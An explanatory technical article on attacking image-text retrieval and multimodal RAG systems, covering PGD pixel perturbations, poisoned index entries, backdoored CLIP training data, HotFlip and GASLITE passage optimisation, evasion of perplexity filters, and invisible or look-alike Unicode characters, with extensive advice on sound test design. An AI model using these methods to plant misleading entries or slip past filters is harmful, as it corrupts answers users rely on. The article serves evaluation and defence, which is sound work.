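# Adversarial images and poisoned entries in image-text retrieval

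## How image-text search works and how an image can mislead it

Image-text retrieval means searching a large collection for images that fit a piece of text, or texts that fit an image. Photo libraries, shopping sites and web search engines use it, as do AI assistants that look up pictures or scanned pages before answering a question. Older systems relied on words people had attached to an image, such as tags and captions, while newer ones compare the content itself. A neural network called an encoder turns each image or text into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and the system treats two items as related when their embeddings point in nearly the same direction.

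Anyone who can add an image to the collection can therefore try to change its embedding while leaving the picture looking much the same. An adversarial image is one whose pixels someone has altered to shift its embedding or a model's output. A poisoned entry, the broader term, is an image, a text or an image-text pair that someone adds to a collection to mislead the system. In *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024) mention spam, manipulated product search and misinformation as likely uses, and consider collections of user uploads, such as posts and product listings, especially exposed.

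### Two encoders and one space

Much of the research on these attacks uses CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) or one of its relatives. Radford, Kim and colleagues introduced CLIP at OpenAI in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). It has an image encoder and a text encoder whose outputs have the same length, so a text and an image can be compared directly. Both kinds of output lie in a shared embedding space.

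The two encoders learned from 400 million image-text pairs collected from the internet. An earlier attempt to predict the exact words of each caption proved slow, so the team set an easier task: given a batch of images and a batch of texts, work out which text belongs to which image. A batch of N pairs yields N × N possible pairings, of which N are real. CLIP's batches held 32,768 pairs, which makes more than a billion pairings with one right answer per image. Training pushes the embeddings of real pairs together and those of the wrong pairings apart, and the name for this is contrastive training. For image i the loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

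loss(i) = −log( exp(xᵢ·yᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(xᵢ·yⱼ / τ) )

Here xᵢ is the embedding of image i and yⱼ is the embedding of text j, both scaled to length 1, and the sum runs over every text in the batch. The fraction is the share of the total weight that belongs to the matching text. The full loss is the mean of two averages, one of this term over the images and one of the corresponding term for each text against all the images.

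The temperature τ controls how much small differences in similarity count. In CLIP it settled at 0.01, where a correct text with a similarity of 0.30 outweighs a wrong one with 0.25 by a factor of about 150. At a temperature of 1, the factor would be 1.05. A matching pair therefore only has to be slightly closer than its competitors and need not be close in absolute terms, which matters for attacks.

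CLIP is no longer a strong encoder. On a benchmark of 36 image tasks, *MMEmb-R1* (2026) reports scores of 37.8 for CLIP and 64.9 for VLM2Vec-V2, which was built from a vision-language model. On a later version of the benchmark, with 78 tasks that include video and documents, *WeMM-Embedding* (2026) reports 80.6, then the highest score on the leaderboard. Small models have improved too. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026), the smallest on that leaderboard, outperforms several with more than 8 billion parameters. *Building with Gemini Embedding 2* (Löber, Loher and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial Google model that places text, images, video, audio and documents in one space. Some of these systems use a single model for both images and text instead of CLIP's pair, but they still produce an embedding for each item, which an attacker can target.

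### Ranking by cosine

The usual measure of how closely two embeddings agree is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The cosine of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. An image search system encodes its whole collection, the gallery, as vectors in advance. When a query comes in, the system encodes it too, computes the cosine between its vector and that of every image in the gallery, and returns the k images with the highest cosines in descending order, called the top-k results.

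Suppose embeddings had only two numbers. The query "red bicycle" has the embedding (0.80, 0.60), a photo of a red bicycle has (0.60, 0.80), and an advertisement for a watch has (0.96, −0.28). All three have length 1, so the cosine of any two is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers. The cosine with the query is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 for the bicycle and 0.768 − 0.168 = 0.60 for the watch, so the bicycle ranks first. Now the advertiser alters the advertisement's pixels so that its embedding becomes (0.88, 0.47). Its cosine with the query rises to 0.99 and it ranks first, although a person looking at it still sees a watch.

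The example also shows how attacking a search differs from attacking a classifier. A classifier has a fixed set of labels, and the attack succeeds when the wrong label scores highest. In a search, the altered image reaches the top k only if its cosine similarity to the query is higher than that of the image that would otherwise rank k-th. The same altered image may therefore succeed in a gallery with few good matches and fail in one with many.

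### What each kind of search compares

Search systems differ in which embeddings they set against each other, and an attacker has to aim accordingly.

| Arrangement | The user supplies | The system compares |
|---|---|---|
| Text-to-image search | a text | the text's embedding with each image's embedding |
| Image-to-image search | an image | that image's embedding with each stored image's embedding |
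| Caption-based search | a text | the text's embedding with the embedding of a caption for each image |
| Multimodal RAG | a question, sometimes with an image | any of the above, or blends of image and text embeddings; a model then answers from the results |

In caption-based search, a vision-language model writes a description of every image beforehand, and the search runs over the descriptions. Altered pixels can affect the ranking only by changing what the captioning model writes. Lumer, Cardenas and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Text-Based and Image-Based Retrieval in Modern Multimodal Retrieval Augmented Generation*, call this the typical practice and compare it with direct image embedding on 40 questions about one company's earnings calls. Direct embedding scored 13 percentage points higher on mean average precision over the first five results, a measure of how well the relevant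 items rank. The two methods used different embedding models, so part of that gain may come from the model rather than from skipping the captions. The result still gives operators a reason to move towards direct embedding, where altered pixels can affect the ranking without first changing a caption.

One design in *Beyond Text* (2024) searches text summaries of images but stores the original images and passes them to the answering model, so an image with a harmless caption can still influence the answer.

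That answering step distinguishes retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) from plain search. A RAG system has a knowledge base, a retriever that selects entries from it for a given question, and a generator, the model that writes an answer from those entries. In multimodal RAG, the entries include images; *CrossModalQA* (2026) describes knowledge bases that mix text passages, standalone images and image-text items. In *Vis-Poison*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) treat caption-based retrieval and retrieval in a shared embedding space as the two representative designs. To cause a wrong answer, an attacker must get the retriever to select a planted entry and the generator to follow it.

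When an entry holds both an image and a text, a common method is to add their embeddings together, so whoever writes the entry controls both parts of the sum. *mRAG* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this and other methods on questions about images, using a knowledge base of 50,000 Wikipedia articles and an encoder called EVA-CLIP. Comparing the user's image with stored images alone put the right article among the first five results 77.8% of the time. Adding article text to the stored images raised that to 81.6%, while comparing generated captions with generated captions managed only 32.3%. But with an older CLIP-based retriever, adding the user's question to the query image cut the figure from 73.6% to 27.2%. A tester therefore needs to know which vectors the system compares, which the label "multimodal RAG" doesn't specify.

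### Changing the pixels

The standard way to find a harmful alteration is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the case for it as a general test of image classifiers, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as the standard benchmark attack. Against a classifier, PGD raises the model's error. Against a search system, it raises the cosine between the image and a chosen query. Each round has four steps:

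1. Encode the current image and compute its cosine with the query's embedding.
2. Compute the gradient, which shows for every pixel value whether a small increase would raise or lower that cosine.
3. Move every pixel value by a small fixed amount, α, in the direction that raises the cosine.
4. Pull back any value that has moved too far from the original or off the scale of possible values.

With f for the image encoder, g for the text encoder, q for the query and xₜ for the image after t rounds, this is

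xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign( ∇ₓ cos(f(xₜ), g(q)) ) )

where Π stands for the fourth step, the projection. (The method is called descent because programs usually minimise the negative of the cosine, which comes to the same thing.) The gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of the current image, so the attacker recomputes it after every small move. A single large step gives an older and weaker attack, the fast gradient sign method. Zhang and colleagues ran 1,000 rounds for each image. For image-to-image search, the embedding of a query photo takes the place of g(q). An attacker who wants many queries at once can aim at the average of their embeddings, which is the idea behind adversarial hubs.

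Computing the gradient requires the encoder's parameters or a similar enough substitute encoder. With either, the attack's success seems to depend little on the random starting point. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from many random points around the same image and found that the final losses were close together. They tested small classifiers, so the result may not hold for modern retrieval encoders, but it is a good reason to consider a robustness test incomplete without a properly run PGD attack.

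The limit in the fourth step is the perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon). Image files normally store each pixel as three values from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. Encoders use values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so the budget is written as a fraction. A budget of 8/255 lets each value change by at most 8 levels, about 3% of the scale. A value of 120 can end anywhere from 112 to 128, and a value of 3 anywhere from 0 to 11. A budget of 16/255 allows a change of up to 16 levels, about 6%. The budget limits how much each value changes but not how many values change, so PGD can change all 150,528 values in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels.

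Smaller budgets can also do harm. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) shows that altering a photo of a busy street by at most 4/255 makes LLaVA, a vision-language model that uses CLIP's image encoder, output a web link instead of a description.

### The modality gap

CLIP places images and texts in separate regions of their shared embedding space, so a photo of a dog and the words "a photo of a dog" are some distance apart. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Mind the Gap* using 5,000 images with their captions. They defined the modality gap as the difference between the average image embedding and the average text embedding. For CLIP, the length of this difference is 0.82, and the maximum possible distance between two embeddings is 2.

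Researchers disagree about what causes the modality gap. Liang and colleagues argued that an untrained encoder squeezes its outputs into a narrow cone, that two encoders start with different cones, and that contrastive training preserves the distance between them. Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, tested this by giving two encoders identical starting weights and feeding both of them images of handwritten digits. A gap still opened at low temperatures. They argue that the loss can fall when the two encoders' outputs move away from each other, because this lowers the similarity of all the wrong pairings. The experiment was small, but it shows that a gap can form without different starting cones.

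The modality gap's effects on search are clearer than its cause. In *Closing the Modality Gap for Mixed Modality Search*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced a growing share of a text collection with screenshots of the same words. CLIP's ranking score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.22 with texts only and 0.36 with screenshots only. With 99% screenshots it fell to 0.02, because the few remaining texts ranked at the top whether or not they were relevant. In a mixed index like this, text entries have an advantage for any text query, and a poisoned text entry would have it too.

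Subtracting the average image embedding from each image's embedding, and the average text embedding from each text's, removed most of the problem and improved scores on a mixed-search benchmark by up to 26 percentage points. But *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) notes that in earlier experiments, narrowing the gap after training made other tasks worse. The size of the problem depends on the encoder. VLM2Vec, which uses one model for both kinds of input, showed little of this bias in the test by Li and colleagues.

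In a gallery that holds only images, the gap affects ordinary ranking less, because it separates every image from a text query. But it also keeps the cosines of unaltered images low, and an adversarial image can score higher. Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, measured this on ImageBind, an encoder that builds on CLIP, using PGD with full access to the model. Images and their correct labels had an average cosine of 0.29, an angle of about 73 degrees. With randomly assigned labels, the average was 0.09. After an alteration of at most 1/255, the average cosine between an image and its wrong label was 0.57. It rose to 0.92 at 8/255 and 0.96 at 16/255.

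Unaltered images all score within a narrow, low range, and changing each pixel value by one level raises the average image's score well above that range. The test covered 100 images. The exact scores differ between encoders, but in both, an altered image can match a text far better than a genuine picture of what the text describes. For AudioCLIP, correct pairs averaged 0.14, and images altered at 16/255 averaged 0.78.

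### Poisoning the index and poisoning the training data

"Poisoning" covers two kinds of attack that differ in what they corrupt. In the attacks described so far, the attacker leaves the encoder unchanged and adds an entry to the gallery or knowledge base. The entry misleads the system when the retriever compares it with a query, and deleting it ends the attack.

The other attack corrupts the encoder's training data. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) trained CLIP models on 3 million captioned images after adding a few false pairs that matched one chosen image with captions about something else. With three false pairs, the model misclassified the chosen image as intended 40% of the time. They also built backdoors, meant to make the model misread any image that carries a small printed pattern. This worked about half the time when false pairs made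 up 0.01% of the data. Researchers have since tried to find the false pairs before they do damage, as in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025).

Training-data poisoning must happen before the encoder exists, and it affects every system that adopts that encoder. Fixing it requires cleaning the data and retraining, or switching to another model; searching the gallery for suspicious entries would not help. An attacker can add a poisoned entry to a search index at any time, by the same route as any other upload, and the entry works even if the encoder's training data was clean.

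## Setting up the test: the attacker's access, the goal and the measures

The same altered image can score near 100% in one test and near zero in another, because testers give the attacker different access, set different goals and measure success differently. Testers need to settle these points before running an attack, and readers need to check them before comparing results. Security researchers call the attacker's abilities, knowledge and aims the threat model.

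### What the attacker can do

The least privileged attacker can upload an ordinary item, such as a product listing, but can change nothing else. Zhang and colleagues assumed this level of access when they tried their adversarial hubs on an image search application from Pinecone, a vector database company. Another outsider might publish an image on a web page and wait for the operator's crawler to collect it, though this route has its own obstacles. *One Pic is All it Takes* (Shereen, Ristea and colleagues, 2025) also considers an insider who can add and edit documents in a company's collection.

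Whoever uploads an image usually writes its caption too, so *Poisoned-MRAG* (2025) lets the attacker plant whole image-text pairs. In Vis-Poison, Liang and colleagues let the attacker supply only the picture, because some systems write their own captions. In *Hidden in the Metadata*, Edemacu and Shokri (2026) let the attacker edit only captions, tags or alt-text (the description a web page attaches to an image). They describe this as realistic in product listings, news archives with crowdsourced captions and scientific image databases.

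Which kind of access matters depends on how the system scores an entry. Edemacu and Shokri assume a blend of two similarities:

score = α · (q·v) + (1 − α) · (q·t)

Here q, v and t are the embeddings of the query, the image and its text, and α lies between 0 and 1. The ranking depends only on the image at α = 1 and only on the text at α = 0. If α is 0.5, an unrelated photo with a similarity of 0.10 to the query scores 0.45 when its caption is written to reach 0.80. A genuine entry with 0.30 for its photo and 0.50 for its caption scores 0.40 and ranks below it. A test that alters only pixels would miss the easier attack on such a system.

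The tester also has to fix how many entries the attacker may plant. Shereen and colleagues allow one image. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, plant 40 entries, under 1% of each knowledge base they attack. More entries give more chances of retrieval but are easier to notice. *Divide and Doubt* (2026) compares its text attack with an earlier one using the same questions and the same numbers of planted passages and retrieved results. Otherwise, one attack may score higher only because it was allowed to plant more passages.

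### What the attacker knows

In a white-box test, the attacker knows the target model's parameters and can compute exact gradients, which the attacker in a black-box test cannot do. Zhang and colleagues defend white-box tests of encoders by arguing that many systems use public models and by citing Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule from cryptography that security should not depend on keeping the system's design secret. Both are good reasons to run a white-box test, but its result is closer to a worst case than to a forecast, since attacks are often much less effective against an unknown encoder. Testers should therefore run both kinds of test if they have the resources.

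An attacker might know other parts of the system besides the encoder. Some systems have a reranker, a second model that reorders the retriever's selection before the generator receives it. *MM-PoisonRAG* (Ha, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) states the attacker's access to the retriever, the reranker and the generator separately. Shereen and colleagues include cases where the attacker knows the encoder but not the generator, and the other way round. The term "black-box" alone doesn't specify which of these cases applies.

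Knowledge of the queries is easier to overlook. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) tabulate the requirements of 13 text attacks in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, and ten of these require the attacker to know the targeted query. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) separates such attacks from those that an attacker optimises on a sample of likely queries. Yang and colleagues consider advance knowledge of queries unrealistic. Their attacker has only a sample of the medical images in the knowledge base, and they argue that an outsider could extract such a sample by using the system. The attacker sorts the sample into 40 clusters and moves one planted image towards the centre of each.

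How unrealistic this assumption is depends on the attacker's goal, though. Someone who wants to spread a falsehood about a named product can guess roughly what people will ask, if not how they will word it. *Poisoned-MRAG* gives the attacker the exact photo that a user will submit, which is much harder to justify. The hub experiments fall between these two cases, giving the attacker either a few real queries or substitutes from a similar public dataset.

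### What the attacker wants

An attack can aim at one query, a topic or every query. Shereen and colleagues test four cases: a false answer to one question, the same refusal for five neighbouring questions, a different false answer to each of two unrelated questions, and an attack on all questions at once. Zhang and colleagues define a topic as either all the queries that contain a chosen word or a cluster of queries with similar embeddings. Tests of topic attacks should also measure how often the image turns up for unrelated queries, because an advertisement that does this will soon attract complaints.

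What the image must look like also depends on the attacker's purpose. In promotion, the attacker wants people to see the content, so an altered advertisement must still look like an advertisement. In disruption, the attacker only wants to displace useful results, so the image can be noise. Zhang and colleagues call the first kind of image a "rational" hub and the second a "reckless" hub, and point out that a disruptive attacker can ignore the perturbation budget. A test therefore understates the danger if it limits a disruptive attacker to 8/255, and overstates it if it sets no limit for a promoter.

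An attacker may want a RAG system to give a false answer or no answer at all. Shereen and colleagues pursued the second goal by training their images to make the generator output "I will not reply to you!" A ranking measure alone is not enough to tell whether either kind of attack worked.

### What to count

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Recall at k | For each query, the share of its relevant items that appear in the top k, averaged over all queries |
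| Median rank | The middle value, over all queries, of the position at which the item sought appears |
| Retrieval success rate | The share of targeted queries for which the planted entry appears in the top k |
| Generation success once retrieved | Among the targeted queries that retrieve the planted entry, the share for which the system gives the attacker's answer |
| End-to-end success rate | The share of targeted queries for which the system retrieves the planted entry and gives the attacker's answer |

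Recall at k measures the quality of service that users get, so a tester should measure it before and after planting the image. Shereen and colleagues define it slightly differently from the table, counting a query as fully successful when the retriever returns any relevant image. If the retriever returns one of two relevant images, their definition gives 100% and the table's gives 50%.

The choice of k matters more. When Zhang and colleagues added one hub to a gallery of 5,000 images, recall at 1 for the genuine images fell from 48.4% to 10.9%, but recall at 10 fell only from 81.0% to 79.8%, because the hub took first place and pushed everything else down by one. Measuring only recall at 10 would have missed almost all of the damage, so k should match the number of results that users see or that the generator receives.

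Median rank is useful when a planted image often ranks near the top without reaching it. If the image's positions for five queries are 1, 1, 2, 40 and 900, the median is 2 and the mean is about 189. The median doesn't reflect how badly the attack failed on the last two queries, so it should supplement a success rate.

For a RAG system, the last three measures in the table are related, because end-to-end success is retrieval success multiplied by generation success once the planted entry is retrieved. If the retriever returns the planted entry for 80 of 100 targeted queries, and the system gives the attacker's answer for 56 of those 80, retrieval success is 80%, generation success once retrieved is 56/80 = 70%, and end-to-end success is 0.80 × 0.70 = 56%. Measuring retrieval and generation separately helps show which one needs repair. Retrieval success of 56% and generation success of 100%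 would give the same end-to-end figure, but the generator would then give the attacker's answer every time the planted entry was retrieved.

Multiplying the retrieval and generation success rates gives the exact end-to-end rate only if the tester measures generation on the queries that retrieved the planted entry. Liang and colleagues gave each poisoned picture directly to the generator for every query. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the attacker's answer for 69.5% of the pictures. With CLIP as the retriever and 30,000 other photos in the knowledge base, retrieval succeeded for 66.75% of queries. The product is 46.4%, and the lowest end-to-end rate they report for that generator across three encoders is 46.35%. The approximation worked well here, probably because the system passed only the top-ranked image to the generator, so the generator saw a single image in both tests.

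Papers can use the same label for different measures, so their figures may not be comparable. ASR-G (attack success rate in generation) means success when the picture is supplied directly in Vis-Poison, but end-to-end success in *Poisoned-MRAG*. Shereen and colleagues use it for the average similarity between the system's answer and the attacker's, which isn't a share of queries. On that scale, attacks that failed to carry over to other models still averaged 0.46, presumably because a true and a false answer to the same question resemble each other. *Divide and Doubt* defines retrieval recall as the share of planted passages that the retriever returns, so a query that returns three out of five scores 60%, even though it did retrieve poison.

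The rule for recognising the attacker's answer can also affect the measured result. Edemacu and Shokri require the system's answer to appear word for word in the planted caption, which misses paraphrases. Liang and colleagues judge answers with the same language model that approved the poisoned pictures during their creation. This keeps the standard constant, but the model's usual mistakes can affect both the approval of pictures and the judging of answers.

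### How a test can mislead

Scoring an image on the queries used to optimise it shows only that the optimisation worked. Zhang and colleagues avoided this for their general hubs by optimising on 100 captions and scoring on 25,000. However, they optimised and scored each topic hub on all the queries in its topic. These hubs ranked first for 100% of the queries in a cluster, but a cluster held only 25 queries on average, and the figure doesn't show how the hubs would rank for a new query on the same topic. Ha and colleagues likewise optimised one image on every query of the task. For their attack on all queries, Shereen and colleagues set aside 20% for scoring, which is sound practice, though it left only about 10 to 20 queries. If an attack targets one known question, scoring on that question is fair, but the tester should also try other wordings.

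Very small samples also make the measured rates imprecise. In the single-question test by Shereen and colleagues, each rate comes from one question and five starting images, so a retrieval rate of 0.60 means three images out of five. A standard confidence interval for that result runs from about 23% to 88%. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, made 100 hubs for each general test and reported the spread.

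A small gallery also makes an attack look more effective. Zhang and colleagues used a gallery of 200 images for image-to-image search, where an image ranked at random would appear in the top ten for one query in 20. With 5,000 images, the chance is one in 500. Shereen and colleagues used 1,000 and 1,538 page images, whereas *Poisoned-MRAG* used 481,782 image-text pairs and the text corpora in *Divide and Doubt* hold 2.7 and 5.2 million passages. In Vis-Poison, retrieval success fell as the knowledge base grew.

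But a collection's size is a poor measure of how many relevant items compete with the poisoned one. In their benchmark of text attacks, Zhang and colleagues kept the questions and added more passages that contained the correct answers. The success rate of one well-known attack fell from 62% to 11%, and then to 3% after a larger addition. In the original collection, the top five results for most questions had included only one correct passage. Liang and colleagues filled their knowledge bases with general photo collections. One of their questions concerns a hummingbird called the blue-chinned sapphire, and such collections are unlikely to hold a second picture of it. Even among 30,000 photos, the poisoned picture may have competed with few relevant ones. Testers should therefore report how many relevant items the system retrieves for each query before the attack.

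Some tests put the planted image into the generator's context by hand. This is a legitimate way to study the generator alone, and Shereen and colleagues label such results clearly, but the results can differ greatly from what users would experience. When the context contained only their image for all queries, the generators output the target reply almost word for word, but GME, one of the encoders, never ranked that image first. Generation success also depends on what else is in the context. In a sample of 180 cases from Vis-Poison, it fell from 70.6% when the generator received only the poisoned image to 63.1% when it received the top three images.

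The score also depends on whether the generator can answer the questions without retrieval. In Vis-Poison, Liang and colleagues asked six generators the questions without retrieval, and they answered 49.3% correctly on average. The poisoned picture produced the attacker's answer for 76.4% of the hard questions and 63.3% of the easy ones, so the choice of questions alone can move the result by 13 percentage points. Ha and colleagues removed questions that the model could answer unaided. This ensures that retrieval matters, but if the pattern in Vis-Poison holds generally, it also selects the questions on which poisoning works best. It seems better to keep both kinds of question and report their results separately.

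The tester should also run the system without an attack. Yang and colleagues compare no retrieval, clean retrieval and poisoned retrieval. On multiple-choice questions about one set of chest X-rays, GPT-4o scored 87.4% without retrieval and 89.6% with it, so retrieval gave little benefit for an attack to remove. On one set of tissue images, retrieval raised GPT-4o's score from 0% to 66.6%. The clean run can also show that a retriever is too weak to be worth attacking. In Edemacu and Shokri's tests on one dataset, OpenCLIP ranked the right image first for 97.8% of the questions and SigLIP for 15.2%. For a false-answer attack, the tester can also use the clean run to exclude questions where the system already gives the attacker's answer.

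Finally, the tester should plant the same image without the alteration as a control. *Poisoned-MRAG* includes this control, and on one dataset the retriever returned the unoptimised pairs for only about 1% of queries, so nearly all of the attack's retrieval success came from the optimisation. In Vis-Poison, by contrast, the attacker starts from a picture that truly answers the question and edits one detail. In 98.9% of sampled cases, the edit moved the picture's embedding by a cosine distance of less than 0.2. The unedited picture would probably have ranked about as high, so the retrieval rate mostly reflects the picture's real relevance. The edit's effect appears in the answers. The six generators answered 83.6% of the questions correctly when given the clean pictures, and gave the attacker's answer to 69.8% when given the edited ones.

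## Why altered pixels are harder to notice than altered text

An attacker can change any pixel in an image slightly, but can change text only by whole characters or words. This makes it easier to move an embedding without anyone noticing by altering an image than by altering text. Recent attacks on text have narrowed this gap, though, and some attackers don't need to hide their changes.

### Small steps and whole-token swaps

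The gradient gives a rough estimate of how much a perturbation budget can achieve. Let s be the similarity between an image and a query. If every pixel value xᵢ moves by ε in the direction that raises s, then

gain ≈ ε · Σᵢ |∂s/∂xᵢ|

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 terms in this sum. If every derivative has a size of 0.0001, moving one value by 8/255 changes the similarity by about 0.000003, but moving all of them raises it by about 0.47. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the similarity by about 0.001. Ordinary camera noise therefore has little effect on a search ranking, while an equally faint pattern that follows the gradient can change it substantially. The estimate holds only for small changes to the image.

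A text encoder adds an obstacle because it splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a list of numbers, the token embedding, for each one. Zhuang, Khramtsova and colleagues (2025) point out in *Document Screenshot Retrievers are Vulnerable to Pixel Poisoning Attacks* that the gradient cannot pass through this lookup to the text itself. The gradient indicates how to change a token embedding, but the changed embedding usually matches no token in the vocabulary, so the attacker has to replace the whole token with another.

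Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, found a cheap way to rank the possible replacements. For a swap from token a to token b, with token embeddings e_a and e_b, the estimated gain is

score(a → b) = (e_b − e_a) · ∇ₑs

where ∇ₑs is the gradient of the similarity with respect to the token embedding at that position. A single gradient computation scores the whole vocabulary. But a swap is a jump, often a long one, and the gradient is reliable only nearby. Attackers therefore use the score to draw up a shortlist and then run the encoder on each candidate.

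An attacker can change all 150,528 of the image's pixel values at once, each by too little to see, and the effects add up. A 20-token passage has only 20 positions to change, and a reader can see every swap. This makes the image easier to alter unnoticed, even though a vocabulary of 32,000 allows about 640,000 single-token swaps in the passage, over four times the number of pixel values.

Few token swaps preserve a text's meaning. Ebrahimi and colleagues tested this on a film-review classifier, allowing only replacements with a similar token embedding and the same part of speech. They fooled it on 41 sentences, 2% of those it had classified correctly.

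### Passages built to rank

Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, dropped the requirement to preserve meaning. They started from a random passage of 50 tokens and made 5,000 attempts to improve it. In each attempt, they picked a position, used the HotFlip score to choose 100 candidate replacements and tested them against a group of queries. With the Contriever encoder, one such passage appeared in the top 20 for 84% of unseen questions. With another encoder, DPR, the rate was 0% for one passage and 19% for 50 passages.

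The passages are nonsense. One that targets basketball questions contains the words "bulls elk parades scanning outta kr pound posts". Making the passages longer beyond a certain length makes little difference. On a version of Contriever with further training, 50 passages of 20 tokens each did as well as longer ones.

This search was slow, but Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025), in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, cut the time per passage from four hours to 15 minutes. They targeted the average embedding of a batch of queries instead of computing a gradient for each query. They also confirmed most of the original results.

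The search has also become more effective. GASLITE, the attack in *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2024), averages the gradient over 50 slightly different versions of the text and changes up to 20 positions per round. It also discards any candidate that would split into different tokens once written out as text, a problem that had weakened earlier attacks. Ben-Tov and Sharif attached 100 optimised tokens to a fixed message and targeted 50 known queries, one at a time. The resulting text ranked first for every query on all nine encoders they tested.

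On one of these encoders, MiniLM, the average cosine with the query rose from 0.02 for the message alone to 0.97, about as high as altered images scored against wrong labels in the ImageBind test described earlier. Ben-Tov and Sharif also calculated how well an attack would perform if it could place a passage's embedding exactly at the average of the targeted queries, and GASLITE achieved most of that success. Text attackers can now rank highly even though they have to work with whole tokens, but the attack is harder to hide because anyone can read the optimised words. One example for Harry Potter queries begins "So wizard tickets ideally ages Radcliffe trilogy".

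Text attacks work less well when the queries vary widely. With 100 passages, GASLITE reached the top ten for only 5% to 20% of mixed queries on most encoders. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, a single image hub ranked first for 85% of captions. However, the passages competed with 8.8 million others and the image with 5,000, so the size of the collection may explain much of the difference.

### Perplexity and fluent passages

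Nonsense is easy for a program to find. The usual signal is perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σᵢ log P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) )

Here n is the number of tokens and P is the probability the model assigns to each token given the ones before it. A perplexity of 28 means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 28 equally likely tokens. Zhong and colleagues found that GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, separated their passages from Wikipedia text almost perfectly.

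An attacker who expects the filter can optimise against it. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that a perplexity filter also caught plain GASLITE passages, so they tried three changes: adding perplexity to the optimisation objective, cutting the optimised part to ten tokens, and choosing only tokens to which GPT-2 assigned a high probability. All three versions kept most of their success after filtering. However, the filter was lenient, because they had set its threshold high enough to let every genuine passage through.

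The attack in *SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) starts from the genuine passage that ranks first for a query. It changes up to three tokens at a time and rejects any version with a perplexity above 50. A language model then adds a sentence that states the false answer in the passage's own style. To compare this attack with earlier ones, Qian planted one passage per query in a collection of 361,000. Qian also asked ten people with experience in language research to rate 150 passages of each kind they were shown.

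| Passages | In the top 10 | Average perplexity | Flagged as suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | – | 28.4 | 7.3% |
| HotFlip | 72.3% | 847.2 | 83.3% |
| GASLITE, with a fluency limit | 76.8% | 38.6 | not tested |
| SilentRetrieval | 84.6% | 32.4 | 14.7% |

The retriever was Contriever, which Ben-Tov and Sharif found unusually easy to attack, so the success rates are probably on the high side. The perplexities are more informative. A filter with a perplexity cutoff of 50 caught only 8.7% of the SilentRetrieval passages, and nearly 5% of genuine passages also exceed that value. In this collection it would flag about 300 of the 3,452 planted passages and about 17,000 genuine ones, so it is useless on its own.

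Readers did somewhat better. They flagged 22 of the 150 SilentRetrieval passages and 11 of the genuine ones, a difference that could be due to chance. They judged how the passages read, not whether the claims were true, so someone who knew the subject might have caught more.

The perplexity limit constrains text roughly as epsilon constrains images. When Qian tightened it from 50 to 30, the share of queries with the planted passage in the top ten fell from 84.6% to 76.3%, and loosening it to 80 raised the share to 87.9%. But requiring fluent text is a weaker condition than requiring unchanged content. Altered pixels hide especially well the mismatch between what an item shows and how the encoder represents it. An altered advertisement can show only a watch and still rank for "red bicycle", while SilentRetrieval begins with a passage on the right subject and adds a visible claim.

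### Invisible and look-alike characters

Some changes to text are invisible. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, has separate entries for the Latin "a" and the Cyrillic letter that looks like it. It also has characters with no visible form and control characters that reverse the display order or delete a neighbouring character. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) reports that 130 of 235 control and formatting characters left no visible trace in a terminal, a text document or a spreadsheet file, though some may show up in other programs. According to *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026), invisible and look-alike characters also survive being sent by text message and look the same on Android phones and iPhones.

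Replacing a letter with a look-alike can turn a common word into rare or unknown tokens. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), replacing 5% of the characters, about 15 per text, let 13% of samples evade a detector of AI-written text. Replacing 20% let 41% evade it, and replacing more made no difference. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) describes using look-alike characters to hide names and main verbs from a fact-checking model, which also affected its retrieval of evidence.

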